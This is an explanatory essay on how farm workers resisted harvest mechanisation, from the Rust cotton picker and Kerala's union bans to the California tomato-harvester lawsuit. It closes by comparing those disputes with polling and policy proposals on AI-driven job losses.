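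On 31 August 1936 Mack Rust showed the cotton picker to the press at an experiment station in Stoneville, Mississippi. By then he and his brother John had built ten machines and sold two to the Soviet Union, where John had gone with the shipment to show people how to run them, according to Time's *Picker Problems*. One observer told the magazine that if the picker succeeded, it would end family-size farms and tenancy. The Memphis Press-Scimitar was enthusiastic, but most Southern papers disliked the idea even if the machine worked. The Jackson Daily News wanted it sunk in the Mississippi River, according to Cotton Grower's *Out of Necessity Comes Invention*.

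The Rusts had already promised to soften the effect on Black workers. Earlier in 1936 they had become trustees of Delta Cooperative Farm, a 2,100-acre cooperative plantation near Hillhouse, Mississippi, according to Time's *Letters, Apr. 6, 1936* (1936). They also considered leasing their machines instead of selling them, which would have let them set conditions on how growers used them. By December 1937 they had changed their leasing plans, according to the headline of Science News' *Rust Brothers Change Original Plan to Lease Cotton-Pickers* (1937).

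In August 1938 the Rust brothers announced a foundation. Each brother would take no more than ten times the pay of the lowest-paid worker in their factory, according to *Cotton Picker*, a newspaper report in Papers Past. That limit would apply however many machines they sold.

The limit on their pay never mattered much, because their company made little profit and went bankrupt in the early 1940s. International Harvester began commercial production of its own picker in 1948, and in 1949 John Rust agreed to let the Ben Pearson Company of Pine Bluff, Arkansas, make his. Rust became wealthy, repaid his debts and endowed college scholarships in Arkansas and Mississippi, according to UALR Public Radio. The scholarships did some good, but middle-aged pickers who lost their work in the 1950s were unlikely to get them.

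The Rusts' plan would have failed even with better finances. Growers who disliked their conditions could have waited a few years and bought from International Harvester, so the brothers would have lost sales without protecting many hand pickers. Only a rule that applied to every manufacturer or every grower could have protected the workers, and no such rule existed. Refusing to sell at all would only have delayed the loss of work somewhat, because other inventors were also developing picking machines.

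Charles Berry of Greenville, Mississippi, saw no need to protect cotton pickers from machines. He wrote to Time in 1936 that Black workers should welcome an end to such menial work, and that every labour-saving machine had eventually raised the living standards of the people it replaced. He also expected machines to pick a large proportion of Southern cotton within five years, but they did not reach 10% of the American crop until 1951. Berry may have been right about many of the pickers' children, but the pickers who lost their work last were much less likely to benefit from mechanisation.

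### Kerala's farm unions

Kerala's farm labourers, who had strong unions, held machines back for longer than tenants in the American South did. When farmers in Kuttanad, an important rice-growing region, brought in tractors in the early 1970s, workers resisted strongly, according to *The Agrarian Question and Mechanisation of Agriculture*. In 2008 the Kerala State Karshaka Thozhilali Union, a farm workers' union allied with the governing Communist Party of India (Marxist), still maintained what a news agency called an "unofficial ban" on rice harvesting machines.

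That March, heavy rain fell before farmers had finished the harvest. It damaged more than 11,000 hectares of rice, and early estimates put the loss at 50 million rupees, or about 4,500 rupees a hectare, according to Oneindia's *Trade union militancy, unseasonal rain damage paddy crop* (2008). Growers and the opposition Congress party blamed the union, arguing that machines could have brought the crop in sooner. Two days later, leaders of the opposition alliance defied the ban by cutting rice with harvesters in Kuttanad in front of the press, Oneindia's *UDF demands introduction of harvesting machine, launches stir* (2008) reported. Their leader, Oommen Chandy, said the alliance was not against the working class.

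The union's opponents had an interest in blaming it, and nobody can say how much of the loss was due to the rain alone. But the episode shows how the politics had changed. A ban that protects workers' wages is easier to defend when there are plenty of workers to bring in the crop, and by then farmers in Kerala often could not find people for heavy manual work even at comparatively high wages. *The Agrarian Question and Mechanisation of Agriculture* finds that workers and their unions had become more favourable to machines, and that labour opposition no longer explained why mechanisation kept failing. Part of the reason was that holdings were tiny and scattered, and that people often kept land as an investment rather than farming it.

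Farmers could also get around the unions by giving up rice, which would end the harvest jobs that limits on machines had protected. Many wanted to switch to crops that needed less labour, and the unions campaigned to keep the land in rice, claiming that labourers had a right to work.

### What decided the outcome

Workers were less likely to resist machines when there was other work nearby, as in the English parishes close to manufacturing towns. Other work also made farm labour scarcer and more expensive, which gave farmers more reason to buy machines. Resistance therefore tended to last while labour was plentiful, when farmers lost least by giving in. In England and Kerala it faded as workers became scarce and fewer of them needed to resist.

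Plentiful labour did not help the Southern tenants, who had few other jobs to go to in the 1930s, because their landlords had different incentives from English farmers. An English farmer who put his machine away kept the peace and saved on poor relief, while a Southern landowner who kept his tenants gave up part of a federal payment.

Organising did not reliably help workers resist farm machines. The English labourers delayed mechanisation without a union, while the Southern Tenant Farmers Union could not stop the evictions. Organising could also speed up mechanisation, as when a strike by Ohio farmworkers led a tomato processor to make its growers adopt the harvester. Unions helped most when employers could not easily replace the workers or switch crops.

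The vote seems to have mattered more, though three cases are too few to be sure. English labourers had no vote before or after 1832, and Southern states kept most Black tenants from voting. Neither group could make a government protect its work. Kerala's labourers could vote, and the party allied with their union was in power in 2008. They also had the strongest union, so the effect of their votes cannot be separated from that of union action in the fields.

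None of these workers received compensation designed for people who lost work to a machine. The closest thing was English poor relief, which was paid for by farmers' taxes, so employers could not keep all the savings from machines and leave others to bear the cost. American tenants had a contractual claim but depended on landowners to honour it. The Rusts' promise depended on the success of one company. In California, farm workers later challenged the state university for spending public money on the tomato harvester, which gave them a claim against an institution accountable to taxpayers.

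Delaying mechanisation helped older workers most. An English labourer of fifty who kept his winter threshing until 1840 avoided most of the loss the machine could have caused him, and his grandchildren would probably not have wanted the job.

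## The dispute over publicly funded tomato harvesters in California

Breeders and engineers at the University of California created both the harvester that replaced the state's tomato pickers in the late 1960s and the tomato it picked. The university is a land-grant university, a public institution founded with federal land or money to teach and do research in agriculture and other practical subjects. Pickers could blame the farmers who bought the machines, as English labourers could over threshing machines in 1830, but they could also blame a university that their own taxes helped fund. From the early 1970s, farm workers and their allies took this complaint to Congress, the state legislature, the university's governing board and finally the courts.

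### The university's research and who paid for it

The harvester was part of a larger programme. University scientists also devised a way to plant the new tomato precisely enough for the machine and tested a chemical to ripen it, according to Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* (1978). The California Agrarian Action Project, which campaigned for small farmers and the rural poor and later sued the university, co-wrote the article, so it gives one side's case. The article reports that the university had 29 mechanisation projects under way at its Davis and Riverside campuses, costing $1.8 million a year out of an agricultural research budget of $50 million.

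Critics said the public paid for 93% of this work. The United Farm Workers, the union led by Cesar Chavez, gave a breakdown for the 1975–76 financial year in *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, its own account of the dispute, written for The Nation in 1978.

| Source of money | Share of the university's mechanisation research |
|---|---|
| California's general fund | 69.5% |
| Marketing orders | 17.6% |
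| Agricultural industry | 6.5% |
| Federal government | 6.4% |

The critics' 93% includes money from marketing orders, which is hard to classify. Under California law, the growers or processors of a crop can vote to impose a levy on everyone who produces it, and a board they choose spends the proceeds on advertising or research. The levy is compulsory, like a tax, but the industry pays it and decides how to use it. If it counts as industry money, taxpayers paid for about 76% of the research and the industry for 24%.

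The industry's quarter share may have given it more influence than its size suggests. The university provided professors' salaries and laboratories, but most of the money for research staff and supplies had to come from outside. Isao Fujimoto, a researcher at Davis, found that the outside funders had the greatest influence on which research went ahead. The evidence of such influence is weaker for the harvester, because Jack Hanna had been breeding a machine-harvestable tomato for more than a decade before growers took much interest in it.

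Some of the university's leaders also had a personal stake in the industry. Chester McCorkle, a vice-president, sat on the board of the canning company Del Monte, as did one of the Regents, who govern the university. The Regents' chairman was managing partner of a firm that owned tomato land.

### "Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times"

In 1972 Jim Hightower, who directed the campaign group Agribusiness Accountability Project, published *Hard Tomatoes, Hard Times*. He argued that the land-grant universities had used public money to serve large farms and food companies, and had neglected small farmers, farm workers and consumers. The title also raised a complaint for shoppers, because breeders had toughened the tomato to suit the machine. After counting the damage to workers, rural areas and the land, the group concluded that "mechanization research has been a bad investment" (quoted in Science for the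 People).

A Senate subcommittee on migratory labour took up the argument in hearings that year. The hearing record includes Hightower's summary of the book and excerpts from it. Concern about research on farm machines had spread beyond farming, and the witnesses included representatives of the National Consumers League and the Center for Study of Responsive Law, founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

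### The union's bills and its meeting with the Regents

The United Farm Workers at first did little about mechanisation, because it was still fighting growers for recognition. After 1975, when California passed a law giving farm workers the right to organise, the union tried to negotiate protection against mechanisation in its contracts. But a grower who agreed to pay for it had to compete with growers who had not. John and Mack Rust had met the same difficulty when they tried to attach conditions to their cotton picker. Appeals to growers' sense of responsibility did not work either.

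In spring 1977 the union turned to the legislature with two bills written by state Assembly member Art Torres. One would have required a study of social effects before the state spent public money on mechanisation research. The other would have created a fund to assist and compensate displaced farm workers, paid for by a tax on those who directly profited from the machines. A committee defeated both.

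The Assembly also nearly imposed the studies through a condition on the university's budget. At hearings that April, James Kendrick, the university's vice-president for agriculture, admitted that none of its 1,500 agricultural scientists was analysing the social effects of their research. William Friedland, a sociologist at the Santa Cruz campus, had wanted to study how a lettuce harvester would affect lettuce workers, but the administration would not fund the work. McCorkle opposed the condition, arguing that researchers needed "freedom of inquiry". After heavy lobbying by the university, legislators removed the condition from the final budget.

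On 16 February 1978 the union told the Regents that it did not oppose mechanisation. It congratulated the university on its technical success but said this was only half of the task, and that the other half was to help the workers who lost their jobs. It asked the Regents to join it in urging Governor Jerry Brown to appoint an independent committee to study the effects of the research on farm workers.

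Kendrick replied that the university "does not decide public policy or compensate losers among conflicting societal interests". In principle it is reasonable for scientists to invent and elected politicians to deal with the consequences. But the university had just lobbied those politicians not to require any study of the consequences, which makes the reply much less convincing.

The union's forecasts were too high. It expected machines to eliminate more than 120,000 jobs in thirteen crops, including lettuce, melons and fresh tomatoes, and to raise California's unemployment rate by 1.2 percentage points. Workers still harvest those three crops mostly by hand.

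### Bergland and federal research money

The dispute reached the federal government through Bob Bergland, a Minnesota farmer who was President Carter's Secretary of Agriculture. In 1979 Bergland said he would not put federal money into "any project that reduces the need for farm labor". Growing Produce's *Fruit Growers, It’s Time to Mechanize or Die Trying* takes the quotation from a 2000 paper by three engineers for the Center for Immigration Studies.

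Accounts differ on what Bergland then did. Runsten and LeVeen, writing in early 1981, say he abruptly cancelled all federal money for labour-saving research in California. The department's own documents describe something milder. Its Agricultural Mechanization Task Force first met on 1 July 1980, to hear *Remarks prepared for delivery by Deputy Secretary of Agriculture Jim Williams* (1980). In the foreword to USDA's *A Time to Choose* (1981), Bergland wrote that advisers and officials were drawing up guidelines to ensure that public money for mechanisation served the public as a whole. Both accounts can be true if the department withdrew money first and wrote its guidelines afterwards.

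*A Time to Choose* came out of a long inquiry into who gained and lost from changes in farming. Bergland held public meetings in ten regions in 1979, and *Structure of agriculture* (Bergland, 1979) is the record of the one in Fresno, in California's farm belt. *A Time to Choose* found that research and advice had generally gone to larger, more innovative farms, on the theory that the benefits would trickle down to the rest. It called technological change "almost never neutral". It also questioned the economic case for labour-saving research, because energy and capital were becoming more expensive relative to labour.

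Bergland left office in January 1981, when Ronald Reagan became president, and the report came out the same month. Any federal ban probably had little direct effect in California, since the federal government had paid for only 6.4% of the university's mechanisation research. Runsten and LeVeen thought the greater threat was that the state might impose its own ban.

### The lawsuit of 1979

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project and 19 farm workers, represented by the legal aid organisation California Rural Legal Assistance, sued the Regents. They alleged that the university's research favoured large farm businesses and harmed small farmers, workers and consumers. They also alleged that some Regents had interests in companies that benefited from the research, and that using public money to help private producers was an illegal gift. The Los Angeles Times article *UC Ordered to Alter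 Focus of Farm Research* reports that the plaintiffs blamed the harvester for putting 18,000 farm workers out of work and 3,500 growers out of business.

Over the next eight years, the plaintiffs dropped or judges dismissed every claim but one, which concerned the federal money that the university received under the Hatch Act of 1887. In 1987 Judge Raymond Marsh of the Alameda County Superior Court ruled that the university had broken that law by not taking small farmers, consumers and workers into account. He read the act, together with later laws, as requiring the university to give primary consideration to the small family farmer.

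Marsh ordered the university to set up and supervise a process to ensure that its Hatch Act research took account of every group Congress had meant to help, above all small family farmers. He did not forbid any project or award anyone money. The university had 90 days to produce a plan and had to report its progress every year for five years. Federal research money was only about $4 million a year out of $116 million, but it supported 528 of the university's 1,327 agricultural projects, so the process would have covered a large part of the programme.

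The university appealed. The California State Grange, a farmers' organisation, joined the case on its side, and lawyers for the federal government filed a brief supporting the university. On 25 May 1989 three judges of the California Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the ruling, in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*.

The judges considered only whether Congress had required the process that Marsh ordered. They followed *Chevron*, a 1984 US Supreme Court decision. Under *Chevron*, if Congress had clearly answered the question in a law, that answer was final. If it had not, a court had to accept any permissible interpretation by the agency that ran the programme.

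On the first step, the judges found no such requirement. The words "small family farmer" do not appear in the Hatch Act or in the records of how Congress passed it. The act lists broad aims, including efficient production, a prosperous rural life and the welfare of consumers, and ranks none of them above the others.

On the second step, they looked at how the Department of Agriculture ran the programme. In its manual, the department told research stations to review projects for scientific merit, but did not tell them to work out who would gain or lose. The department had approved the university's procedures and checked every project that received Hatch Act money.

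The plaintiffs had argued that other farm laws showed what Congress wanted, mainly a 1977 law declaring that no agricultural programme should put family farms at an unfair economic disadvantage. The judges answered that this law required only an annual report to Congress. They added that Congress had created a separate research programme for small farms, which suggested that it had not meant to narrow the Hatch Act to help them.

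Another Supreme Court decision, *Vermont Yankee* (1978), counted against the plaintiffs. Under it, judges usually may not require an agency to follow procedures beyond those set by Congress. The university had argued that its projects should depend on scientific merit alone, while the plaintiffs had argued that it was ignoring the purposes of the act. The judges declined to choose between these positions, saying that the judiciary was "not the forum to debate national farm policy".

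The appeal court did not find that the harvester was harmless. The judges pointed out that the trial court had never found that Hatch Act money paid for research that injured small farmers or anyone else. Marsh had decided the case on facts both sides accepted, chiefly that the university had no process for considering who its research would affect. Neither the plaintiffs' victory in 1987 nor their defeat in 1989 therefore establishes how many people the machine made worse off.

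The Supreme Court overturned *Chevron* in 2024, so American courts no longer defer to agencies in this way. The plaintiffs would probably still lose today, because the Hatch Act does not mention small farmers and *Vermont Yankee* still applies.

### How many jobs the harvester took

The union counted the workers in the tomato harvest in each of three years. Runsten and LeVeen give the size of the crop and the amount of harvest work in worker-weeks (one person working for one week).

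| Year | Harvest workers, by the union's count | Harvest work in worker-weeks | Crop in million tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 50,000 | 378,500 | 3.0 |
| 1972 | 18,000 | 206,800 | 4.5 |
| 1976 | 27,000 | 195,600 | 5.1 |

Between 1964 and 1976 the union's count of workers fell by 46% and the amount of work by 48%. The two sources agree well over the whole period but disagree about 1972. The union's figures imply that 32,000 people, or 64% of the workforce, had lost their jobs by then, but the work had fallen by only 45%. If both figures are right, the average worker did more than eleven weeks of harvest work in 1972, compared with about seven and a half in 1964. Either the season had become longer for those who remained or the union's count for that year is too low.

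The plaintiffs said 18,000 jobs were lost, while the union said 32,000. The union also said 18,000 workers were left in 1972, so someone may have confused the jobs lost with the workers remaining.

Who lost those jobs matters more than the exact number. At the peak of the 1964 harvest, about 38,000 pickers, or 89%, were braceros. Congress had already decided to end their programme, so they would have lost the work even without the university's machine. The other pickers numbered fewer than 5,000. By the union's own count, 18,000 people worked on the harvest in 1972, so more people from the American workforce were harvesting tomatoes after the machine than before it.

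This weakens the charge that the harvester threw tens of thousands of Californians out of work, but it does not refute the workers' complaint. Without the machine, growers who lost the braceros would have had to find other pickers, probably at higher pay, or leave some of the crop unpicked. Runsten and LeVeen conclude that the main losers were Mexican migrants who would otherwise have had those jobs. The sorting jobs that replaced picking also paid less. Women held about 80% of them, and a 1965 university study had recommended hiring women.

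The university maintained that its research had little or no effect on workers. Its best evidence was that the tomato industry expanded, which created jobs in canneries, transport and manufacturing. Runsten and LeVeen cite a 1978 study by Brandt and others which estimated that the new jobs roughly equalled those lost. They doubt that many field workers got the new jobs, because the canneries were unionised and paid about twice as much for the same sorting work. The new jobs also made up for fewer of the losses in the country as a whole. California's share of American processing tomatoes rose from around 50% in the early 1960s to more than 90% in 1980, so part of its gain was a loss to growers and workers in states such as Ohio and New Jersey.

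The union had a much stronger case against the next machine, the electronic sorter, which growers began fitting to their harvesters in the mid-1970s. It used light sensors to reject green tomatoes and cut the number of workers sorting on each harvester from 15 to 20 down to between two and six. John Powers, an engineer at Davis, was the first to apply this kind of colour sorting to farm machinery. Electronic sorters handled 19% of the crop in 1976 and nearly all of it by 1981. Runsten and LeVeen put the loss at 12,000 to 14,000 jobs, about half of the 1976 workforce, with no new jobs elsewhere to make up for it.

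These people were already working in the fields, and many were migrants who had spent their savings on the journey north. Science for the People describes one of them, Flavio Martinez, a former bracero who had settled legally in California and supported six children largely on eight weeks of tomato work. In 1977 the ranch that had employed him for eight years told him there was no work.

### Could the winners have paid the losers?

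Economists sometimes judge a change by whether those who gain could pay the losers in full and still be better off, and whether they do pay. Schmitz and Seckler (1970) applied this compensation test to the harvester in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*. They compared the savings from machine harvesting with all public and private spending on developing the machine, and found a gross return of about 1,000%, or ten dollars for every dollar spent. The return was still highly favourable after they subtracted the wages that displaced workers had lost.

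Figures in Runsten and LeVeen's study allow a rough repeat of the main steps for 1969. Machines picked 98% of that year's 3.37 million tons and saved between $5.41 and $7.47 a ton after the cost of the machine. At the 1964 rate of 0.126 worker-weeks a ton, the harvest would have taken about 425,000 worker-weeks. It actually took 182,000, so the machines removed about 243,000 worker-weeks. The table uses a value of $80 for each, or forty hours at $2 an hour.

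| | Lower saving | Higher saving |
|---|---|---|
| Total saving from machine harvesting | $17.9 million | $24.7 million |
| Left after paying for all the lost wages ($19.4 million) | −$1.5 million | $5.3 million |
| Left if displaced workers earned half of that elsewhere | $8.2 million | $15.0 million |

Compensating workers for every lost week would have used up most or all of the saving, because growers spent part of what they saved in wages to buy and run the machines. The gain remains large only if displaced workers found a good deal of other work, which was easier in 1969, when unemployment was low, than in the mid-1970s. These calculations probably overstate the lost wages, since growers would have planted fewer tomatoes without the machine.

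They also leave out the cost of cleaning the fruit. The machines gathered soil and leaves along with the tomatoes, and Science for the People says that removing the dirt cost canners $75 million in 1975. That is about $10 a ton, or $6 in 1965 prices, which would cancel most of what growers saved. The figure comes from the machine's opponents, and only part of the cost is due to the harvester, since hand-picked fruit needed washing too.

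The harvester probably passed the first half of the test but failed the second. Schmitz and Seckler observe that tomato pickers had no organisation, so nobody demanded or received compensation. Most of the pickers of 1964 had gone back to Mexico, and no public body tracked the rest. According to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, the machine's effects on the farm labour market remain unknown.

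By 1977 tomato workers had a union, and the fund that Torres proposed would have been affordable. Suppose 13,000 sorters each lost eight weeks of work, at forty hours a week and $3 an hour. Replacing that pay would have cost about $12.5 million, or roughly $2.50 a ton spread over the 1976 crop, when growers were receiving $47.40 a ton. Growers would have noticed a one-year levy of 5%, but they were already used to paying levies for research.

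### Growers who gave up tomatoes

Science for the People says that within ten years the harvester forced out 85% of the state's 4,000 growers of canning tomatoes. FERN, a news organisation that covers food and farming, puts the figure at 80%. The first machines cost about $25,000, and critics estimated that a typical grower planted about 45 acres of tomatoes, less than half of what one machine could harvest in a season.

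The starting figure of 4,000 growers is doubtful. Runsten and LeVeen reproduce a table of California's tomato growers in 1964 that lists only 1,072. Estimating from the midpoint of each size band, these growers had about 113,000 of the state's 143,000 acres. If there were 4,000 growers, the other 2,900 or so would have averaged only about ten acres each. Many growers did not plant tomatoes every year, so some of those who left were giving up a sideline rather than a farm. Even so, most growers in the table were too small to make full use of a machine, which put them at a clear disadvantage unless a canner leased them one.

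California's farms were also large long before the harvester. In 1900, farms of 1,000 acres or more contained about half of the state's farmland, compared with 1% in Iowa. The university's research extended this existing pattern to tomatoes, which small growers had still been able to raise.

### Prices and the threat from Mexico

The university defended its research as a way of keeping food cheap. The union replied that the price of a can of tomatoes had risen by 111% since 1964, while food prices overall had risen by 90% and those of other produce by 76%. This comparison proves little, because it does not show what the price would have been without the machine. Science for the People calculated that the harvester's saving, if passed on in full, would have lowered the price of a can by only 3%. An effect that small would be hard to detect amid the large rises in food prices of the 1970s.

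The prices that canners paid to growers give a slightly better indication. After inflation, the price per ton fell by about a fifth between 1964 and 1970, as the machine spread, but it rose sharply in 1974 and was back at its 1964 level by 1976. Shoppers may have gained a little for a few years. The top four canning companies controlled more than 80% of California's tomato processing, according to one critic's testimony in 1977, so they were in a good position to keep much of the saving.

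The case for the harvester depends more on what would have happened without it. Del Monte and other canners had recently opened plants in Mexico, and many people in the industry believed the crop would move there if wages rose far enough to attract American pickers. Runsten and LeVeen think at least some of it would have. If tomato growing had left California, as white asparagus growing did, the cannery jobs would have gone with it.

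But the growers of the early 1960s did not foresee how many Mexicans would keep coming to work in California without legal status. California's strawberry growers never got a machine, and they were harvesting far more fruit in the late 1970s than when the braceros left. Tomato growers might have managed similarly, although they needed far more pickers for a much cheaper crop. Without the harvester, California would probably have kept a smaller canning-tomato industry with more harvest jobs per ton, but nobody can say whether it would have had more harvest jobs in total.

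Philip Martin and Alan Olmstead, economists at Davis, argued against the charges in *The Agricultural Mechanization Controversy*, a 1985 article in *Science*, while the lawsuit was still under way. They worked for the university being sued, but the evidence on braceros and farm size supports their side, and the Mexican threat lends it some weight. The evidence on electronic sorters and compensation supports the union. The lawsuit concentrated on the harvester, where the workers' case was weaker.

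### Mechanisation research after the lawsuit

Public research on harvesting machines shrank over the following decades. By 2000 the Department of Agriculture had only one harvest mechanisation project, which was poorly funded, according to the engineers' paper that Growing Produce quotes. The engineers blamed Bergland's policy for gradually ending public funding for such work. They wanted that funding restored, so they had a reason to stress a political cause.

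Martin told Capital Public Radio that young engineers and plant scientists moved on to other subjects because they saw that labour-saving machines would bring them controversy and do nothing for their careers. This account is plausible, and it would explain how a lawsuit that the university won could still discourage research. But it is one economist's recollection, and there is no count of the people who changed fields.

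The timing favours the other explanation, that farm workers had become easier to find. In a 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies, Martin dates the decline to the 1970s, but the California suit began only in 1979, and the university still had 29 mechanisation projects in 1978. Hightower's campaign started earlier, but at the time the university defeated every attempt to restrict its research.

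Plentiful labour could discourage mechanisation before there was any controversy, as it did with lettuce. University engineers had a lettuce harvester in the field by late 1964, two years after they started. Growers did not adopt it, partly because it was complicated and expensive and did not trim the lettuce as hand cutters did. They also had a better option, which was helping their former braceros immigrate legally and continuing to employ them. The shift to legal immigrants was apparently complete by 1966.

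The electronic tomato sorter, by contrast, spread to nearly the whole crop between 1976 and 1981, during the union's campaign, Bergland's ban and the lawsuit. Growers had a strong reason to buy it because tomato workers had won a rise of 50 cents an hour after strikes in 1974. The political dispute did not stop adoption once labour had become expensive and a machine was ready.

Labour stayed cheap for most other crops. Workers without legal status kept arriving in large numbers until the 2008–09 recession, and farm wages remained about half of other wages. Growers therefore had little reason to pay for machines or press the university to design them. In 1983, Scientific American's *Labor-Intensive Agriculture* warned that American fruit and vegetable growers were exposing themselves to cheaper imports by relying on these workers and postponing mechanisation.

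Plentiful labour therefore probably explains most of the decline, and it would have reduced demand for new machines even if nobody had sued. The lawsuit and Bergland's policy probably had more effect on what public researchers chose to study. Those choices would have mattered little while workers were easy to find, but more once they became scarce, because a machine such as the tomato harvester took about twenty years to develop. Farm wages had risen to almost 60% of other wages by 2019. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adjusting to Higher Labor Costs* (2022), growers of fresh fruit and vegetables are again considering labour-saving machines, as well as more guest workers and smaller harvests.

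## The politics of AI job losses compared with farm politics

Farm workers lost most of their disputes over machines partly because many of them could not vote, while landowners and growers were well organised. The people whose work AI can most easily do have more schooling and money, and they can vote, but it is less clear whether they can defend their jobs any better.

### Who is exposed to AI

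Rakesh Kochhar's 2023 analysis for the Pew Research Center, *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, rated 41 kinds of work activity by how far AI could do them or help with them, then ranked occupations by how much they depend on the activities that suit AI best. The most exposed quarter of occupations employed 19% of American workers in 2022, including 27% of those with a bachelor's degree and 12% of those who had only finished high school. Pay in these occupations averaged $33 an hour, compared with $20 in the least exposed jobs. The measure counts tasks that AI helps with in the same way as tasks it takes over, so it is not a forecast of job loss.

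Many exposed workers currently gain from AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll from March 2026, 49% of white-collar workers said they used AI to help with their jobs, compared with 18% of blue-collar workers. The share was 62% in households with incomes above $200,000 and 11% in those below $50,000. An accountant who finishes early thanks to AI benefits as a farmer did from a tractor, but may later be displaced like the farmer's hired hand. On farms, the people who gained and the people who were displaced were usually different, so each group knew which side to take.

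Exposed workers are also poorly organised. Only about 6% of American private-sector employees belong to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the payroll data, the clearest losers so far are young people whom firms did not hire, and they have no employer to strike against. Similarly, the Mexican migrants who would have picked California's tomatoes if there had been no harvester took no part in the dispute.

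AI also threatens the kind of worker who lost out to earlier mechanisation. According to Acevedo's *Harvesting Hope*, a Stanford University student paper, about 74% of California's farm workers have no high school diploma, 59% do not qualify for unemployment insurance, and estimates of the share without legal status run from half to three-quarters. The Los Angeles Times article *Could AI robots with lasers make herbicides — and farm workers — obsolete?* describes a 2024 demonstration of weeding machines in a lettuce field, hosted by researchers from the University of California, Davis. One was a $1.4 million machine that finds weeds with AI and burns them with lasers. A grower who owned one said it did the work of about two crews in 24 hours. Several growers there said they had trouble finding people to weed by hand.

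### Worry about jobs and worry about safety

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys and found that more Americans viewed AI negatively than positively in each. The wording changes the size of the gap. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer when it asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good.

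Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for the polling centre AP-NORC, reports a poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. But "too fast" could refer to jobs, safety or something else, such as the electricity that data centres use.

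Other poll questions cover these worries separately. Questions about jobs appeared in Quinnipiac's March poll, a Gallup survey with Bentley University (reported in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Konduparty described for the American Bazaar. The question about survival appeared in Quinnipiac's next AI poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

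| Question | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer job opportunities, more, or make little difference? | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% fewer, 7% more, 18% little difference |
| Will AI reduce or increase the number of US jobs over the next decade? | Bentley–Gallup, May 2026 | Nearly 80% reduce, 6% increase |
| Are you worried that AI could put you or someone in your household out of work? | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 53% worried, 37% not |
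| How concerned are you that AI may make your job obsolete? (employed people only) | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 30% very or somewhat concerned, 69% not |
| How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned, 25% not |

Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but fewer than a third of workers fear for their own. The figure is higher when polls ask about the household, because a respondent may be thinking of a partner or a grown-up child. Workers' concern about their own jobs is rising, though. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) puts it at 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. Concern was higher among white-collar workers (32%) than blue-collar workers (22%), which fits the exposure measure. People who expect the harm to fall on others may favour a law against it, but they are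 less likely to strike.

Young people are the most pessimistic about jobs. In March, 81% of Generation Z, the youngest group in the poll, expected fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of baby boomers. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) finds that their concern about AI is growing. The pessimism about jobs extends beyond the United States, according to a Pew survey of 37 countries reported in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

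The worry about safety is broader. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Some 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. On the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI than stop it.

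Worries about AI safety and about job losses call for different laws, such as safety tests for models and a fund for bookkeepers. Voters seem to want both. In an AP-NORC poll reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

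A campaign could draw on widespread distrust. In September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In March, only 5% thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, while 47% thought they did not, up from 37% a year earlier, and 46% said they did not know enough to say.

But neither US party has a clear lead on AI. Some 23% of adults trust the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% say neither would do a good job. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities in both parties. Americans who fear for their jobs have no obvious party to turn to, unlike Kerala's farm labourers, who had one allied with their union.

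### Today's proposals and the farm ones

The table compares the main current measures with their farm counterparts, chiefly two bills that failed in California in 1977, one for an impact study and one for a levy to help displaced workers.

The terms of the layoff-reporting laws come from Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The terms of the limits on replacing teachers come from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which supported those limits. The summary of the Sanders–Casar bill follows Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

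| Measure | Terms | Status in early December 2026 | Farm counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Layoff notices must include information on AI when it wholly or substantially caused the losses; the state publishes quarterly totals and studies AI's effect on hiring | Law; takes effect in July 2027 | The 1977 impact study, but after the event |
| New York's layoff notices | Employers disclose whether AI is a reason | In force since 2025 | None |
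| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Layoff notices cover links to AI; employers tell applicants when they use it in hiring | In force since October 2026 | None |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Companies and federal agencies report AI layoffs to the Department of Labor for a public report | Before Congress | The 1977 impact study, but after the event |
| California SB 928 and AB 2148 | AI may not replace California State University faculty; public school staff must be people | Law | Kerala's limits on rice harvesters |
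| "Robot tax" | Large companies that replace workers with machines pay a tax that helps the workers harmed | Proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, October 2025 | The 1977 levy and fund |
| "Token tax" | About 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models goes to the government to redistribute | Suggestion by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, May 2025 | The 1977 levy |
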